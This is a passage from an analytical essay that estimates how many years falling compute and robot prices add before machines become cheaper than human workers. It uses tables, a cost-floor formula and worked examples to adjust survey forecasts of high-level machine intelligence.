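| 10-fold | 0.5 years | 2.0 years | 5.3 years |
| 5-fold | 0.7 years | 2.9 years | 7.6 years |
| 3-fold (algorithms alone) | 1.0 years | 4.2 years | 11.1 years |
| 1.7-fold (lowest science scores) | 2.1 years | 8.7 years | 23.0 years |
| 1.49-fold (chips alone) | 2.8 years | 11.5 years | 30.6 years |

Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ord looked at the newest model at each date, and the cost of using that model to the full can rise even while every existing ability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose while the price of any given score fell. For the cost condition, the answer to Ord's question determines *R*, and the answer to Epoch AI's determines *f*. If each new ability arrives at a higher multiple of human pay, the delay grows, but only with the logarithm of that multiple.

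Epoch AI gives reasons to expect costs to fall more slowly in future. Part of the decline comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent. These small models also tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and be less dependable elsewhere, so benchmark prices may overstate how fast costs are falling for real work.

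### Robots and other physical equipment

None of these measurements covers robots. GDPval leaves out manual work, METR's tasks are done on a computer, and prices per token don't include the cost of motors or batteries. For physical tasks, both *R* and *f* have to be assumed.

Suppose a robot costs $300,000 and lasts for three years of 2,000 working hours each. That is $50 an hour, plus $10 for power and repairs, so its *R* is 3 when compared with a worker who costs $20 an hour. If the robot's total hourly cost falls by 30 per cent a year, it reaches parity in 3.1 years; if it falls by 10 per cent a year, parity takes 10.4 years. If the robot could instead work 6,000 hours a year and still last three years, its total cost would already be about $27 an hour, close to the worker's.

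Costs may also stop falling before they reach the wage. If materials, energy and repairs keep the machine's cost above a minimum *m*, expressed as a share of the human cost, and only the rest falls by the factor *f*, the delay becomes

*t* = ln[(*R* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)] / ln *f*

Suppose a machine starts at three times the human cost (*R* = 3), and part of its cost, equal to 0.8 times the human cost, never falls. If the rest falls by 30 per cent a year, the machine takes 6.7 years to match the human cost, compared with 3.1 years if its whole cost falls at that rate. If the minimum is above the human cost, the machine never becomes cheaper.

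Robot bodies can become cheaper before the software to control them is good enough. Suppose a suitable body costs ten times as much as a worker in 2026 and its cost falls by 30 per cent a year. It would then cost the same as the worker in 2033, so if the software is ready only in 2045, cost adds no delay. If the cost fell by only 10 per cent a year, the body would not match the worker's cost until 2048, which would add a delay of three years. The price of robots therefore matters most to forecasters who expect capable software early, or who think the last physical tasks will need equipment that nobody makes yet.

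### Which tasks justify a later date

Answering the HLMI question carefully means first deciding which task machines will become able to do last, then estimating what it will cost to have a machine do it at that point. The ranges below use measured falls in the price of computing and assume that equipment prices fall by 30 per cent a year.

| Last task | Cost when first possible | Years to add |
|---|---|---|
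| Office work at the cost of present models | Below the human cost | 0 |
| Long software tasks at the limit of an agent's ability | 3 to 6 times | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Mental work that at first needs enormous amounts of computing | 100 to 1,000 times | 2 to 4.3 |
| Physical work with fairly expensive robots | 3 to 10 times | 3.1 to 6.5 |
| Physical work with very expensive robots | 100 times | 12.9 |

A much longer delay than this is hard to justify for mental work. If prices fall fivefold a year, the cost condition would add ten years only if the first capable machine cost almost 10 million times as much as a person, or $488 billion a year against a $50,000 salary. If prices fall by 30 per cent a year, the machine would have to cost 35 times as much as a person.

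Most respondents will not be certain which task comes last. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance to mental work with a one-year delay, and a 40 per cent chance to physical work with a 6.5-year delay, should add 3.2 years on average. A split ballot the size of the 2023 ESPAI could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 years or more, so it might show no clear effect of the clause even if every respondent applied the cost condition.

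Researchers who answered the first ESPAI had reason to add more time for the cost condition. The 2016 questionnaire showed some of them a 20-fold fall in hardware prices over ten years, which is a factor of only 1.35 a year. At that rate, a machine that starts at 100 times the human cost would take 15.4 years to reach parity, compared with two or three years at the rates measured for language models since 2024.
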